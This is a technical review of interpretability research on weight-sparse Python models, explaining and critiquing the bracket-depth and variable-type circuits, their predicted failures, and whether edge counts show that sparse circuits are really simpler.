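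The circuit comes from csp_yolo2, the larger of the two models. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of it, slightly weaker than the "confident" they use for the quote circuit. The circuit works in three steps. It detects opening brackets, averages them over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold.

### Averaging in place of counting

The circuit starts in the embedding table, where the embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711) that act as bracket detectors. In layer 2, attention head 125 adds the three together in value channel 12. The value is high at every `[` and presumably close to zero at most other tokens.

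Head 82 in the quote circuit attends mainly to the opening mark. Head 125 attends to everything equally, because its query is nearly zero and its keys are the same at every token. Either property would be enough to give all tokens the same score. If $v$ is the value at an opening bracket and other tokens have a value of zero, the head's output at token $t$ is

$$a_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\le t}v_s = v\cdot\frac{\text{number of opening brackets so far}}{t}$$

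The head writes this average to residual channel 1249 at every token. Gao and colleagues call the channel "list depth" or "nesting depth", and say its magnitude encodes the depth.

If $v=1$, a nested list with two opening brackets gives an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens and 0.02 over 100. A flat list, with one opening bracket, gives 0.1 and 0.01. The circuit relies on the nested list having twice the signal of the flat one at any given length. But the nested list at 100 tokens has a much weaker signal than the flat list at 10. Channel 1249 measures how frequent opening brackets are, which tracks depth only among prompts of similar length.

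Gao and colleagues also mention a node in the bracket task that takes three distinct values, depending on whether the text is outside a list, in a singly nested list or in a doubly nested list. If they mean channel 1249, the values can't all be fixed, because the two for text inside lists shrink as the text gets longer.

### The attention sink as a threshold

Next, head 80 in layer 4 reads channel 1249 into its query (channel 4). Because this model has attention sinks, the query can determine whether the head reads from any token at all.

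The arithmetic is simplest if every token has the same key $k$ and the same value $u$ in this head. Gao and colleagues don't give the keys and values, so this is an assumption. With query $q$, $n$ tokens so far and a sink term of $e^{b}$ in the denominator, the head's output is

$$o = u\,\frac{n\,e^{qk}}{e^{b}+n\,e^{qk}}=\frac{u}{1+e^{-(qk+\ln n-b)}}$$

This is the same sigmoid that pruning uses to compute its gradients. The output is close to zero when $qk+\ln n$ is well below $b$, because nearly all the attention goes to the sink, and close to $u$ when $qk+\ln n$ is well above $b$. Since $q$ grows with the average in channel 1249, the head switches on when opening brackets are frequent enough. Gao and colleagues describe the same behaviour, with $q\cdot k$ far smaller than the sink outside lists and in flat lists, and far larger in nested lists.

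Head 80 writes its output to residual channel 1079, which they call "nested list close". A positive value there raises the score of `]]`.

The threshold keeps channel 1079 near zero until the model is in what appears to be a nested list. In principle, the final matrix could instead read channel 1249 directly and, with a suitable constant, favour `]]` whenever the average was high enough. But that would also make the model slightly more likely to predict `]]` at every token of any file that contains brackets.

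The table shows the whole computation for three lengths. The numbers are made up, with the query times the key equal to 200 times the average and $b$ equal to 13.4.

| Tokens so far | Flat list: average | Flat list: output of head 80 | Nested list: average | Nested list: output of head 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | over 99% of $u$ | 0.200 | over 99% of $u$ |
| 30 | 0.033 | 3% of $u$ | 0.067 | 97% of $u$ |
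| 100 | 0.010 | under 1% of $u$ | 0.020 | under 1% of $u$ |

At 30 tokens the circuit works well. At 100 tokens it treats both lists as flat, and at 10 tokens it treats both as nested. Different made-up numbers would move the working range but wouldn't make it much wider. If the head switches on at a fixed average of $\theta$, the circuit classifies a flat list correctly only when $1/n<\theta$ and a nested one only when $2/n>\theta$, so $n$ has to lie between $1/\theta$ and $2/\theta$, a twofold range. The $\ln n$ term stretches this range slightly because it makes the threshold easier to reach in longer texts.

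The real circuit may do better on short texts because head 125 also has a sink. If that sink isn't negligible, it adds a constant $m$ to the denominator, and the average becomes $v$ times the number of brackets divided by $t+m$, as if $m$ blank tokens came before the text. This would dilute the single bracket in a short flat list, so the list would no longer look nested. Code before the list would have the same effect, as long as it contained no brackets.

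### Does anything subtract closing brackets?

A true count of nesting depth goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that only counts up, because its three detector channels respond to `[` and no step involves `]`. They call the value channel an "open bracket detector".

Taken literally, this description would mean that the circuit never subtracts brackets that have already closed, which would be a serious defect. Python files are full of closed brackets, in earlier lists and in expressions like `scores[0]`. For example, `old = [1, 2]` on one line would make `values = [5, 3` on the next look nested.

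The circuit could still be subtracting closing brackets, even though the diagram doesn't show it. Pruning doesn't mask the token embeddings, so all tokens, not just `[`, can affect channels 759, 826 and 1711. If the embedding of `]` is negative where the embedding of `[` is positive, closing brackets lower the average through the same edges, without an extra node. Gao and colleagues give no values for closing tokens. They describe the brackets that should fool the circuit as "unmatched", perhaps because they expected matched ones to cancel, or perhaps only because their example uses an unmatched one.

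Looking up a few embeddings in the released weights would settle most of this. The answer might be complicated, because `]`, `],` and `]]` are separate tokens, and `]]` would have to subtract twice as much as the other two.

Testing the model's behaviour could also help show whether the circuit subtracts closing brackets. If it doesn't, every new row of a nested list adds another opening bracket to the count. The unfinished list `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6` has four of them, although its depth is still two. A long list of many short rows would therefore keep a strong signal, while an equally long list with a single row would lose it. If the circuit subtracts closing brackets, the number of rows shouldn't matter.

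### Counting by averaging in formal-language research

Researchers who study what transformers can compute in principle know this averaging trick well. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. Its method for averaging over all earlier tokens is to set the query and key matrices to zero, which is close to what training produced in head 125.

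They use the average to recognize Dyck-1, the set of correctly balanced strings made of one kind of bracket. An opening bracket has a value of +1 and a closing bracket −1, so uniform attention at position $i$ gives

$$\frac{O_i-C_i}{i}$$

where $O_i$ and $C_i$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. A string is balanced if this never goes below zero and is exactly zero at the end. Both tests compare the average with zero, and dividing by $i$ can't change whether a number is positive, negative or zero. So the division does no harm in this case, at least in exact arithmetic.

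OpenAI's task is harder because the model must distinguish a depth of one from a depth of two. Both depths are positive, and dividing them by the length changes how they compare with a fixed threshold.

Even for Dyck-1, the division is a problem when the transformer itself has to output a yes or no, because an imbalance of one bracket in a string of length $n$ gives an average of only $1/n$, which the network must distinguish from zero. Yang and colleagues therefore must choose a maximum length in advance and build the tolerance into the weights. They also cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned to approximate this algorithm from data. It is therefore not very surprising to find a version of it in a model trained on Python, but it is surprising that this version lacks the subtraction.

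*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) reviews a hand-written algorithm for brackets that starts the same way, with an average equal to depth divided by position. An MLP then converts that average into a different vector for each depth, and a second attention layer uses the vectors to find the latest bracket that is still open. Recovering the depth from the average requires knowing the position, which the algorithm gets from positional encodings that most of OpenAI's models lack.

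A model without positional encodings could still correct for length. A head that averages a value of 1 on the first token and 0 everywhere else outputs $1/n$. Subtracting 1.5 times that from the bracket average would give $(\text{depth}-1.5)/n$, which is negative for a flat list and positive for a nested one at any length. Yang and colleagues describe a related method that normalizes the two averages together so that the length cancels. Either method would require more connections. Nested lists with very long rows may be too rare in the training text to justify adding them, though nobody has checked.

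Numerical precision also sets a limit. As the text gets longer, the averages for different depths move closer together, and a model needs more digits to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues prove a limit of this kind in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), for transformers with hard attention (all the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens). Even when brackets nest at most two deep, the precision has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. This shouldn't matter for csp_yolo2, because its fixed threshold fails long before precision runs out. OpenAI distributes the model with 32-bit weights, which have ample precision to distinguish 1/256 from 2/256.

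### An unmatched bracket in a comment

The circuit predicts two kinds of mistake, and Gao and colleagues tried both. The first is to treat a flat list as nested because of an extra opening bracket earlier in the file. Their example puts the bracket in a comment:

```python
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

The list is flat and Python ignores comments, so the right continuation is `]`. The model predicts `]]`.

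This happens because head 125 gives every token equal weight when it averages, so a bracket in a comment counts as much as one in the list. This text contains two opening brackets, so its average is the same as that of a nested list with the same number of tokens. In the made-up example above, a 30-token text would have an average of 0.067, and head 80 would be almost fully on.

Gao and colleagues report that the attack succeeds but not how often. They write that it fools "the model", without specifying whether they mean the full model or the pruned circuit, though they do specify the unpruned model for the other attack. An extra bracket would almost certainly fool a circuit that only averages brackets, so the result is informative only if the attack also fools the full model, which has many other parts that could correct the mistake.

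This test is weak evidence for averaging because the bracket in the comment never closes. A model that kept an exact count of open brackets, subtracting the closed ones, would also get a depth of two unless it skipped comments. The attack shows that the model doesn't separate comments from code when it tracks brackets, but not whether it tracks a frequency or a count. Putting a list that has already closed earlier in the code would better test whether the model subtracts closed brackets.

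### Long lists

The second predicted mistake is the reverse of the first. In a long enough nested list, the average should fall below the threshold, and the model should close the list with a single `]`. An exact count would avoid this because the depth stays at two however many numbers follow.

Gao and colleagues found the mistake in the full, unpruned model, and call it "context dilution". They plot the probability of the correct answer, `]]`, which falls from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.2 as lists grow to about 70 elements, passing the threshold below which the model gives the wrong completion. A second plot shows the activation that layer 2 writes to channel 1249, on a scale from 0.1 to 0.275. They report that the failures coincide with the decline in this activation.

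That decline is smaller than the simplest version of the formula would give. If each element takes two tokens, one for the number and one for the comma, `values = [[` is 13 tokens long with 5 elements and 143 with 70. An average over only those tokens would fall by a factor of 11, but the whole scale of the plot covers a factor of less than 3. About 60 extra tokens in the denominator would explain the difference, since 203 divided by 73 is 2.8. The extra could be other code before the list or the effect of head 125's sink. Alternatively, tokens other than `[` may have a small positive value, so that the average levels off above zero. Gao and colleagues describe the activation as proportional to $1/n_{\text{ctx}}$, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context. That description fits best with other code before the list.

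The dilution test is better evidence for the circuit than the comment test, because it involves the full model and few people would think to look for this mistake without knowing about the average. The match with channel 1249 adds less than it appears to, because anything that shrinks as lists get longer would also correlate with the failures. A direct test would be to set channel 1249 in a long nested list to the value it has in a short one and see whether the model goes back to `]]`.

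Another useful test would combine the two attacks. If the circuit description is right, they push the average in opposite directions, so an extra `[` in a comment above a long nested list should make the model close the list correctly again. That result would be hard to explain unless the model used something like the average.

In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on the long lists, and conclude that the weakness isn't a quirk of sparse training. Studying the circuit in csp_yolo2 led them to a failure in ordinary models whose weights nobody can read, which is a good use for an interpretable model. The simplest explanation would be that the dense models also average brackets, but they might fail for another reason, such as having seen few nested lists with rows that long. The test alone doesn't show which explanation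 is right.

### Parts merged and removed by hand

The three steps omit much of the circuit that pruning originally found. Gao and colleagues removed 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, the last layer. To compensate, they rescaled two remaining nodes, the writes to channel 1249 in layer 2 and to channel 1079 in layer 4.

The circuit's parts in layer 3 amplify the signal that layer 2 writes to channel 1249. Head 85 runs essentially the same computation as head 125 in layer 2 and writes its result to the same channel. Another head copies what layer 2 has already written. If layer 3 always adds, for example, half of what layer 2 wrote, then deleting layer 3 and multiplying layer 2's write by 1.5 leaves channel 1249 unchanged.

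Pruning can't make this change, because it can only keep a node or freeze it. Making it by hand gives a simpler circuit, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky. Suppose layer 3's write carried bracket depth mixed with some other information. Replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's write would delete the other information, and the diagram would hide this superposition and make the model look cleaner than it is.

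They checked for this on ordinary Python code. They plotted the two layers' writes against each other and found them highly correlated. They then replaced layer 3's write to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's write, leaving the rest of the model intact. They ran a similar check on the MLP in layer 7, which reads channel 1079 and helps turn it into the final scores. The table gives the increase in pretraining loss for each check, next to the increase from setting the same output to zero.

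| Part of the model | Linear replacement (nats per token) | Zeroing (nats per token) | Share of the damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's write to channel 1249 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | about 18% |
| Final MLP's output | 0.000058 | 0.000269 | about 22% |

In both cases, the linear replacement avoids about four-fifths of the damage. Gao and colleagues call the remaining loss for layer 3 "comparatively negligible" and conclude that what the layer writes is unlikely to be in superposition.

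That conclusion seems a bit too strong. The remaining 0.0007 is small next to 0.004, but it is nearly five times the loss from zeroing the output of the quote circuit's attention head. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different models. Part of what layer 3 writes affects the model's performance and is not a linear function of what layer 2 wrote. It could be a slightly different way of counting brackets, or unrelated to brackets.

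Zeroing is also a harsh baseline. If layer 3 normally writes a positive number to channel 1249, setting that number to zero removes its usual level as well as its variation from token to token. A linear function with a constant term would restore the usual level even if it captured none of the variation. Comparing the replacement with mean ablation, which pruning uses everywhere else, would separate the effect of restoring the level from that of capturing the variation.

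Removing the final MLP is easier to justify for this task. Deleting it alone makes the circuit worse, but rescaling the write to channel 1079 makes up for that. Gao and colleagues point out that this rescaling is equivalent to the scale and shift that pruning already applies to the final scores. The MLP changes how strongly the model prefers one answer, while the earlier layers determine which prompts look nested.

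The hand-editing also makes it difficult to state the size of the circuit. The caption to Gao and colleagues' diagram gives 7 nodes and 4 edges, while the main text gives 6 channels. These are different units, since one channel can supply several nodes. The first count works out if the nodes are:

- one read for the bracket detectors;
- the value channel of head 125;
- the write to channel 1249;
- the read of channel 1249;
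- the query channel of head 80;
- the value channel of head 80;
- the write to channel 1079.

This treats the three detector channels as one and leaves out head 80's key. Counting the detectors separately would give 9 nodes and 6 edges. Gao and colleagues don't list the 6 channels.

The bracket circuit may not be smaller than the quote circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, although the published counts make it look smaller. The quote diagram is complete, but the bracket diagram is captioned as a simplified illustration. The published counts also exclude the 59 channels and neurons that the researchers removed from layers 3 and 7.

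## The circuit that tracks a variable's type

Python programmers don't declare a variable's type, so often the only clue to it is the line where the variable gets its first value. The third task explained by hand, `set_or_string_fixedvarname`, tests whether the model can use that clue later. When the variable `current` appears again, the model should follow it with `.add` if the variable started as `set()` and with `+=` if it started as `""`. Gao and colleagues chose these two types because of how the tokenizer splits them, and they treat `set()` and `""` as one token each.

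As in the quote task, the model has to carry one bit forward to the last token. Here the bit records whether a particular variable is a set or a string. A function may use several of both, so the model has to match the type to the right variable name.

### A fixed name and a varying one

In `set_or_string`, the version with varying names, a circuit has to compare the name at the end of the prompt with the names in earlier assignments, while in the fixed-name version it only has to recognize `current`.

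Gao and colleagues mention that part of the `set_or_string` circuit copies the variable's name to the final token, which activation patching would miss because both prompts in a pair use the same name. The fixed-name circuit has no such step, probably because `current` is a single token, whereas many names take up several tokens and the final token holds only a piece of the name.

### Two hops through a short program

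A program with two variables makes it easier to see what each step contributes:

```python
seen = set()
current = ""
for letter in word:
    current
```

The correct continuation is `+=`. The first hop happens in layer 4, where head 73 attends to recent tokens. At the token `""`, these include the variable name `current`, and the head copies the name's embedding into `""` through value channel 8. The residual stream at `""` then holds both the variable's name and its type, which comes from the token's own embedding. At `set()`, the head copies whatever channel 8 carries for `seen`.

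The second hop happens at the last token, in layer 6. Head 26 computes its query from the name `current` and its keys from the names that head 73 copied. The query matches only the name at `""`, not the one at `set()`, so the head attends to `""`. It then copies the type to the last token through value channels 1 and 11, and the model predicts `+=`.

| Token | Type, from its own embedding | Name, from head 73 | Match with the last `current` |
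|---|---|---|---|
| `set()` | set | `seen` | weak |
| `""` | string | `current` | strong |

Head 73 presumably also copies the name into other tokens soon after `current`, such as the line break. If those tokens carry no type, attending to them weakens the signal without reversing it.

One attention step wouldn't be enough for this program. A single head at the last token could attend to the same name, but that leads to the earlier `current`, which comes before `""` and so can't hold any information about it. The head could instead attend to initial values, but that leads to both `set()` and `""`, with no way to tell which one belongs to `current`. One token has to hold both the name and the type before a later head can use the name to find the type.

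If a prompt contains only one initial value, however, the head could attend to any `set()` or `""` and copy its type, much as the quote circuit attends to any opening mark. So the fixed-name task needs two hops only if its prompts contain other sets or empty strings. Some of them probably do, because the loop in Gao and colleagues' example checks whether a node is in `seen`, which code like this usually creates as a set.

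Pruning kept the name-matching parts, which is modest evidence that the model relies on them. Pruning penalizes every node it keeps, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that it often keeps only a shortcut when two mechanisms both solve the training prompts. If the model had a one-hop route that worked on this task with fewer nodes, pruning would probably have kept that route instead.

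### How much of the name gets through

"Recent tokens" is a loose description, and the circuit's reliability depends on how loose the head really is. Suppose each token gets a fixed fraction $r$ of the attention that the next one gets. The token $j$ places back then gets a share of about

$$(1-r)\,r^{\,j}$$

In `current = ""`, the name is two places before the initial value. Its share of the attention is at most about 15%, when $r=2/3$. The name `seen` on the line above is six places back and gets about 3%. The right name would therefore have more weight, but some of the previous variable's name would be mixed in. A head that picks out the name more sharply would avoid this, but Gao and colleagues don't give the attention pattern.

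A more important limit is that the name passes through a single value channel. Head 73 writes a fixed pattern multiplied by one number at `""`, and one number isn't enough to test whether two arbitrary names are equal. Suppose channel 8 is 3 for `current`, 2 for `seen` and 1 for `total`, and queries follow the same scale. A query from `total` would then score highest at the initial value of `current`, because the largest key gives the largest product.

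This doesn't matter if the circuit only ever has to find `current`, but it means the circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, is closer to a detector for one name than to a general way of looking up variables. The full model may well have the general version. Head 73 probably has 15 other value channels, and pruning would remove any that carry other names because they would be useless in this task.

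### Comparison with induction heads

The two hops closely resemble an induction head, probably the best-known circuit in transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the preceding token into each token. The second attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that earlier token next. For example, if a text contains A followed by B and later A again, the model becomes more likely to predict B.

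Induction heads, which continue the sequence A B ... A with B, appear in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at first, so one layer has to copy A into B before another layer can connect them. The type circuit needs two steps for the same reason, with the variable's name as A and its initial value as B.

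But an ordinary induction head would wrongly predict `=`, the token that followed the earlier `current`. The type circuit has to link `current` to the `set()` after the equals sign, which may be why its first head attends to recent tokens in general and not just to the preceding one. The circuit also has to predict `.add` or `+=`, which may not have appeared before. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it raises the score of the token it attends to. Head 26 doesn't meet that definition in this task, because it attends to `set()` but raises the score of `.add` instead.

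Looser forms of induction are more similar to this circuit. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can also complete patterns whose parts are only similar to the earlier ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word rather than its individual tokens. Models use these heads to translate words. Head 26 also copies a property of what it attends to, but that property is a type, which the model still has to convert into the right syntax.

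*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes another similar mechanism, the "lookback", found in large models that answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a lookback, the model copies a reference into two tokens, the one that stores the answer and the later one where the answer is needed. Attention then matches the two copies. An induction head needs only the first copy, because attention matches it against the later token itself. The fixed-name circuit is like an induction head in this respect. The `set_or_string` circuit may be closer to a lookback, because it also copies the name to the final token.

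These parallels make the two-hop account more plausible, because training often produces pairs of heads like this. They aren't evidence that heads 73 and 26 in particular work this way.

### A weaker account than the other two

Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the other two. They write that they "believe" the model uses the two-step algorithm, based on inspecting the circuit, and they present it as an example of a computation that is only partially interpretable. Their diagram is a "rough schematic". It lists the channels in each head:

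| Head | Query and key channels | Value channels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 73 | 3 | 8 |
| Layer 6, head 26 | 2, 5, 14 | 1, 11 |

The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels in total. The schematic gives no weights and doesn't show which residual channels carry the name or the type, so readers can't check the signs or work through an example as they can with the quote circuit. It is also unclear why head 26 uses three query-key channels. If the name arrives as one number, the channels can't each hold a different part of it. They may together produce a stronger match, or some of them may detect initial values of any kind.

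The biggest gap is that nobody has reported a mistake predicted from this circuit. OpenAI says its partial explanations of the more complicated behaviours predict what the model does. The researchers support this for brackets with two failures that they predicted and then found, but they report nothing comparable for variable types. They checked their descriptions of nodes by activation patching, but give no results for this circuit. Wilam studied the same model independently but recorded only the outputs of MLP blocks and didn't intervene on them, so that work can't show whether the two heads do what the schematic suggests.

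### What a fixed name leaves untested

When `current` is the only variable initialized to `set()` or `""`, a model that matches variable names gives the same answers as one that uses the latest initial value. Other prompts would distinguish the two models. The table compares the two-hop circuit, taken literally, with a one-hop rule that always uses the latest `set()` or `""`.

| Code before the last `current` | Correct | Two-hop circuit | Latest initial value |
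|---|---|---|---|
| `current = ""` | `+=` | `+=` | `+=` |
| `current = ""`, then `seen = set()` | `+=` | `+=` | `.add` |
| `current = set()`, then `current = ""` | `+=` | undecided | `+=` |
| `current = set()`, then `fill = current or ""` | `.add` | undecided | `+=` |

The second row is the simplest test of whether the name matters, because the latest initial value belongs to a different variable.

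In the third row, the variable is reassigned. Head 73 copies the same name into `set()` and `""`, so both have the same key. Head 26 should divide its attention between them and copy a mixture of the two types. If its keys also favour recent tokens, it would copy the type from `""`, which is correct.

But favouring recent tokens would make the fourth row worse, because `""` is only a fallback value for `fill` there and `current` is still a set. The name `current` is again two places before `""`, so head 73 should copy it just as it does in an assignment. So the circuit can't get both rows right. If the full model does, it must use something the schematic leaves out, such as a way to tell an assignment from a mention.

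Such tests are worth running because a transformer can learn to look up variables properly and still use a positional shortcut where both give the same answer. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line is a query for one variable's value. Finding it can take up to four steps, and other chains of assignments act as distractors. Partway through training, the model was right 56% of the time, largely by giving the number from one of the first two lines. Its accuracy later passed 99.9% as it learned to follow the assignments, but it still used the earlier shortcut for many of the programs whose answer was on the first line.

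Large dense models also mix methods. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They replaced the last token's activations with those from a second prompt, chosen so that each method of finding the fact would lead to a different answer. In lists of 20 facts, a fact's position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on matching words and on a direct pointer to the answer. Earlier work with two or three facts had supported position as the only method. It is even harder to distinguish these methods with prompts built around a single variable.

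A similar intervention would work on OpenAI's model, whose weights are public. In the short program above, a researcher could swap what head 73 writes at `set()` and at `""`, so that each initial value carries the other variable's name. The model should then switch from `+=` to `.add` if head 26 matches on the name, but keep `+=` if head 26 uses the latest initial value.

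## How small the circuits are beside those of dense models

The quote circuit has nine edges after a researcher tidied it by hand, and it covers only one easy task. As broader evidence for weight-sparse training, Gao and colleagues compared untidied circuits across the whole task suite. They used one sparse and one dense model with about the same pretraining loss, so both predicted ordinary Python code about equally well. They pruned both models on each task, counted the edges in every circuit and averaged across tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

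The ratio between dense and sparse circuit sizes stayed roughly the same at every target loss tested, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of 0.15. The nine-edge quote circuit can't be compared with a dense equivalent, because nobody has cleaned up a dense circuit by hand.

### An average that hides the individual tasks

Because the averages are geometric means, their ratio equals the geometric mean of the ratios for the separate tasks. A ratio of 16 could mean that every task's circuit is 16 times smaller, or that half the circuits are 4 times smaller and the other half 64 times smaller. Gao and colleagues don't give sizes for individual tasks, and they compare only one pair of models, so we can't tell how much the ratio would vary between training runs.

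OpenAI stores the released circuits by model, task and number of nodes, so anyone can look up the size of a sparse model's circuit for a given task, although the documentation has no table of sizes. The release also includes the weights of three dense models, but Gao and colleagues promise pruned circuits only for the sparse ones. Someone who wanted to compare dense and sparse circuit sizes for the quote task alone would probably have to prune a dense model first.

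### Why counting edges favours sparse models

In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that could have an edge does have one, so the choice of nodes fixes the number of edges. An MLP circuit with $r$ reads, $n$ neurons and $w$ writes has

$$n\,(r+w)$$

edges in a dense model. In a sparse model it has only those that survived training. The sparse circuit therefore gets a lower count even if both circuits have exactly the same number of nodes.

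The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If the weights between those nodes were dense, the same procedure would involve 15 edges. The MLP block would have 2 × (2 + 2) = 8, and the attention block would have 7, because each of its two reads would connect to the query, the key and the value, and the value would connect to the write.

The effect grows quickly with size. In a model with 2,048 residual channels, a neuron has 4,096 possible connections. If 1% of them are nonzero, the neuron has about 41 nonzero connections, which fits the "few dozen" in OpenAI's plain-language account. The second row of the table applies the same 1% to nodes picked at random from one MLP block.

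| Nodes | Number of nodes | Edges with dense weights | Edges with sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quote circuit | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 reads, 100 neurons and 100 writes, picked at random | 300 | 20,000 | about 200 |

The random nodes don't perform any task, yet they have 100 times fewer edges in the sparse model than in the dense one. The gap should be smaller for a pruned circuit, because its nodes have to be connected to be useful. But a ratio of 16 is well within the range that sparsity alone could produce.

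Counting nodes would avoid the problem, but Gao and colleagues don't report node counts for this comparison, and the edge counts are consistent with a wide range of them. Suppose the average circuits had 1,000 edges in the sparse model and 16,000 in the dense one. If the dense edges were all in one MLP block with equal numbers of reads, neurons and writes, they would connect about 270 nodes. If they were spread evenly over 16 such blocks, they would connect about 1,070. The sparse circuit would have about 1,330 nodes if it had the same ratio of nodes to edges as the quote circuit, or 500 if it had two edges per node. So the sparse circuit could have about half as many nodes as the dense one, or about five times as many.

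Counting edges probably doesn't explain the whole result. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* counts nodes instead, and it also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks, with a mixed result on the third.

Counting edges can also be useful, because each edge is a weight that a full explanation has to account for, and 200 weights are easier to go through than 20,000, whatever the reason for the difference. But a model can have a low edge count without organizing its computation any more simply.

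### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Zhang found this in image classifiers. The main experiments start from DeiT-III, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained as an ordinary dense model. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang then used learned masks to find a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether a picture showed that object. To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed the circuits until they all matched their models equally well.

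| Model | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's share of the remaining weights | Weights in the circuit, compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% | – |
| 70% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.2% | about 3 times fewer |
| 90% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.9% | about 9 times fewer |

The pruned models are not much simpler than the dense model, as the other two columns show, although the last column makes them look that way. At 90% sparsity, the circuit holds 24.9% of the remaining weights, or about 2.5% of the original number. The dense circuit holds 22.8% of the original weights. Nearly all of the ninefold reduction comes from the whole model having fewer weights, and the pruned circuit has slightly more nodes than the dense one.

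The weights became more modular as sparsity increased. Zhang divided the units of each MLP block into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, and measured how much more cleanly the real weights split than shuffled ones. This gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits for different objects still shared about the same proportion of their nodes, which should have fallen if the modules corresponded to separate decisions. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the circuits made up about 18% of an average circuit in the dense model and about 20% at the highest sparsity.

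This doesn't show that OpenAI's models have the same problem. Zhang removed weights from a model that had already learned its procedures with dense weights, whereas Gao and colleagues' models spent at least part of their training with few connections. Zhang suggests, plausibly, that training can organize a computation around sparsity in a way that later pruning can't, but the study didn't test this by training a sparse vision transformer. When the weights become sparse can't be the only difference, because Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get their circuits from dense transformers that are already trained. Zhang's result supports only the narrower conclusion that a large drop in edges is weak evidence of simpler computation unless the number of nodes drops too.

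Zhang's study also suggests that normalization may distort comparisons of circuits across models. Removing nodes usually shrinks the vector that the next normalization step rescales, so that step amplifies the remaining nodes and lets a few of them replace many. Zhang limited this amplification. Without the limit, pruned models' circuits could look smaller than those of dense models. Gao and colleagues mention no such limit, and it is unknown how one would change their ratio.

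### Sparser weights, wider models and longer training

The comparison with a dense model holds capability fixed and measures circuit size. Gao and colleagues also trained a series of sparse models to study scaling, in which both vary. These models all have the same number of layers, with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total parameters. The plot of the results covers average circuit sizes of roughly 512 to 4,096 edges and pretraining losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 nats per token. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.3 corresponds to 27%.

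Reducing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the model's total size fixed makes the circuits smaller but worsens the pretraining loss, because a model with fewer connections can learn less about Python.

Making the model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improves both. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of places where a weight could go, so training has more wiring diagrams to choose from. Gao and colleagues put this in terms of information. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of

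$$L_0\log N$$

bits, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ the total number. Each quadrupling of $N$ therefore adds about 2 bits per nonzero weight. For a model with 7.4 million nonzero weights, that is about 15 million extra bits of choice about what connects to what, without a single extra connection.

The gain in capability doesn't depend on how circuits are measured, but the gain in circuit size is open to the same objection as before. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, which leaves each with about half as many connections. A circuit with the same number of nodes could then have fewer edges simply because the model has fewer edges per node.

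Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the pruned circuits larger. This is inconvenient because training for longer is a common way to improve a language model. They don't explain why the circuits grow. Extra training may refine a simple mechanism with small corrections from other parts of the model, so that pruning can no longer remove those parts without exceeding the target loss.

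### The cost in computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. The 16-fold comparison matches the models on pretraining loss, so it doesn't account for this extra computation. A dense model trained with as much computation as the sparse model would be far more capable.

Much of the computation goes into multiplying by zeros. A graphics chip such as Nvidia's H100 gets most of its speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, which perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. OpenAI's training rule leaves the nonzero weights scattered irregularly, so the fast units have to multiply by all the zeros in between. On those units, running a model with 475 million parameters takes about as much computation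 as running a dense model of that size, even if 99% of its weights are zero.

The slower units can skip the zeros but run at about a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues find that they do so only below 1%, probably because fetching scattered weights from memory also takes time. Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model, because it starts with dense weights and needs gradients even for weights set to zero.

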